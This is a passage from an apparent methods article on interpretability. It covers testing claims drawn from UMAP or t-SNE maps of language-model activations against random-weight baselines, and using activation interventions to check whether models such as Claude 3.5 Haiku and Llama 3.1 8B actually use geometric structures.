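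Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They fitted autoencoders to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to identify the tokens that activate it. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance, so the features in the random networks probably depend on each token having the same vector every time it occurs.

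The features were different, though. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a difference between trained and untrained models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The untrained models retained some similarity between input tokens, but none had features with a coherent meaning.

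If a cluster also appears in an untrained network, the text, the tokens or the network's design is enough to produce it. The trained model may still use the cluster, but its presence is not evidence of learning. If the cluster appears only after training, learning is the likely explanation. The comparison should use the original vectors, since UMAP can produce different maps from similar data. For example, one could measure the conductance of the same tokens in both networks.

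It also matters which weights are random. Heap and colleagues randomised all the weights in some copies, but kept the trained token vectors in others. A cluster that survives only in the copies with trained token vectors depends on what the model learned about individual tokens, and the model's later layers may have added nothing to it.

### Tests for common claims

The table lists claims that people often make from maps. The tests use the original vectors, so they would work even without a map.

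| Claim | Relevant score for the map | What a good score leaves open | Test in the original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs are similar | Neighbour overlap of those two points at small k | Whether the distance measures the right kind of similarity | Find each input's rank among the other's neighbours, using several distances |
| Two groups are separate | Neighbour overlap with k near the group size | Whether the gap is real, and how wide it is | Compare conductance with that of random groups of the same tokens, and look for an empty stretch between held-out points |
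| One group is tighter | Correlation and slope of the local radii | Whether sampling, noise or intrinsic dimension explains the difference | Compare local radii at several values of k, with equal samples and repeated measurements |
| Groups form a continuum | Neighbour overlap of the points between them | Whether there is a small step that the map smooths over | Check whether distances grow steadily along a known scale, with no jump at the boundary |
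| A structure emerged in training | Both scores, for a map of each training stage | Whether the model changed or only the layout did | Calculate one measure on the same inputs at each stage, starting before training, and repeat it in new training runs |

A continuum can be hard to tell from separate groups, because the same data may have features of both. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two predictions of how far apart six language models represent the numbers from 4 to 20. The first based the distance between two numbers on the difference between their logarithms. The second added a fixed amount if one number was below 10 and the other was 10 or more. The second fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, with both cosine and Euclidean distance, and the added amount explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance in the distances.

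Cacioli found no such jump at 15, the control, so the numbers seem to form a continuum with a jump between 9 and 10. A map could easily turn that jump into a wide gap or smooth it away.

### Does the model use the arrangement?

None of these tests shows that a model uses the structure. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Apollo Research mainly argues that the positions of feature directions matter. If they didn't, UMAP maps of the features would be a random mess, but the maps contain rich structure. This is reasonable evidence that the positions are not random, but Apollo Research also warns that a powerful method can find structure that the model can't use.

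To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers need to change the model's activations while it is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it reads tokens rather than characters.

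They averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. They then tested the curve in two ways:

- **Removal.** They set the leading components to zero. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.
- **Substitution.** In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter the model's prediction of a line break.

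Removal shows that the model needs information in those dimensions. Substitution shows that a point's position along the curve affects the prediction, but it would also work if the counts lay on a straight line. Some attention heads provide evidence that the model uses the curved shape, because they rotate the curve and a straight line would leave them nothing to rotate. The rotation lines up each character count with a slightly larger line width, which signals that the line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best matches were close to 1.

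Gurnee and colleagues obtained this evidence without a t-SNE or UMAP map, but they needed a known quantity to average over. They acknowledge that their approach is much harder to apply to concepts without an obvious scale.

A clear shape can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in order around a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. When they copied the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such transfers gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month.

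The month names formed a circle at the token where the month appears in the prompt. At the final token, where the model works out the answer, the addition took place around layer 18, but the answers didn't reliably form a circle until layers 22 to 25. A perfect map of the month names would have shown a real circle that the model doesn't use for the addition.

The circle does seem to affect the output later in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues worked mainly at layer 28 of the same model, where they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps. The predicted day went through the intervening days in order when they followed the fitted curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days when they moved in a straight line. Across four tasks, the straight path took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal behaviour as the curve did.

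Other studies find that structure can be present in layers where it has little effect. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found a geometric pattern across many layers that influenced predictions only in the later ones. Cacioli cites earlier work on the arrangement of numbers by size, in which the pattern was present at every layer but had an effect only in the early ones. An intervention therefore supports a claim about a map only if it targets the same layer and token position as the map.
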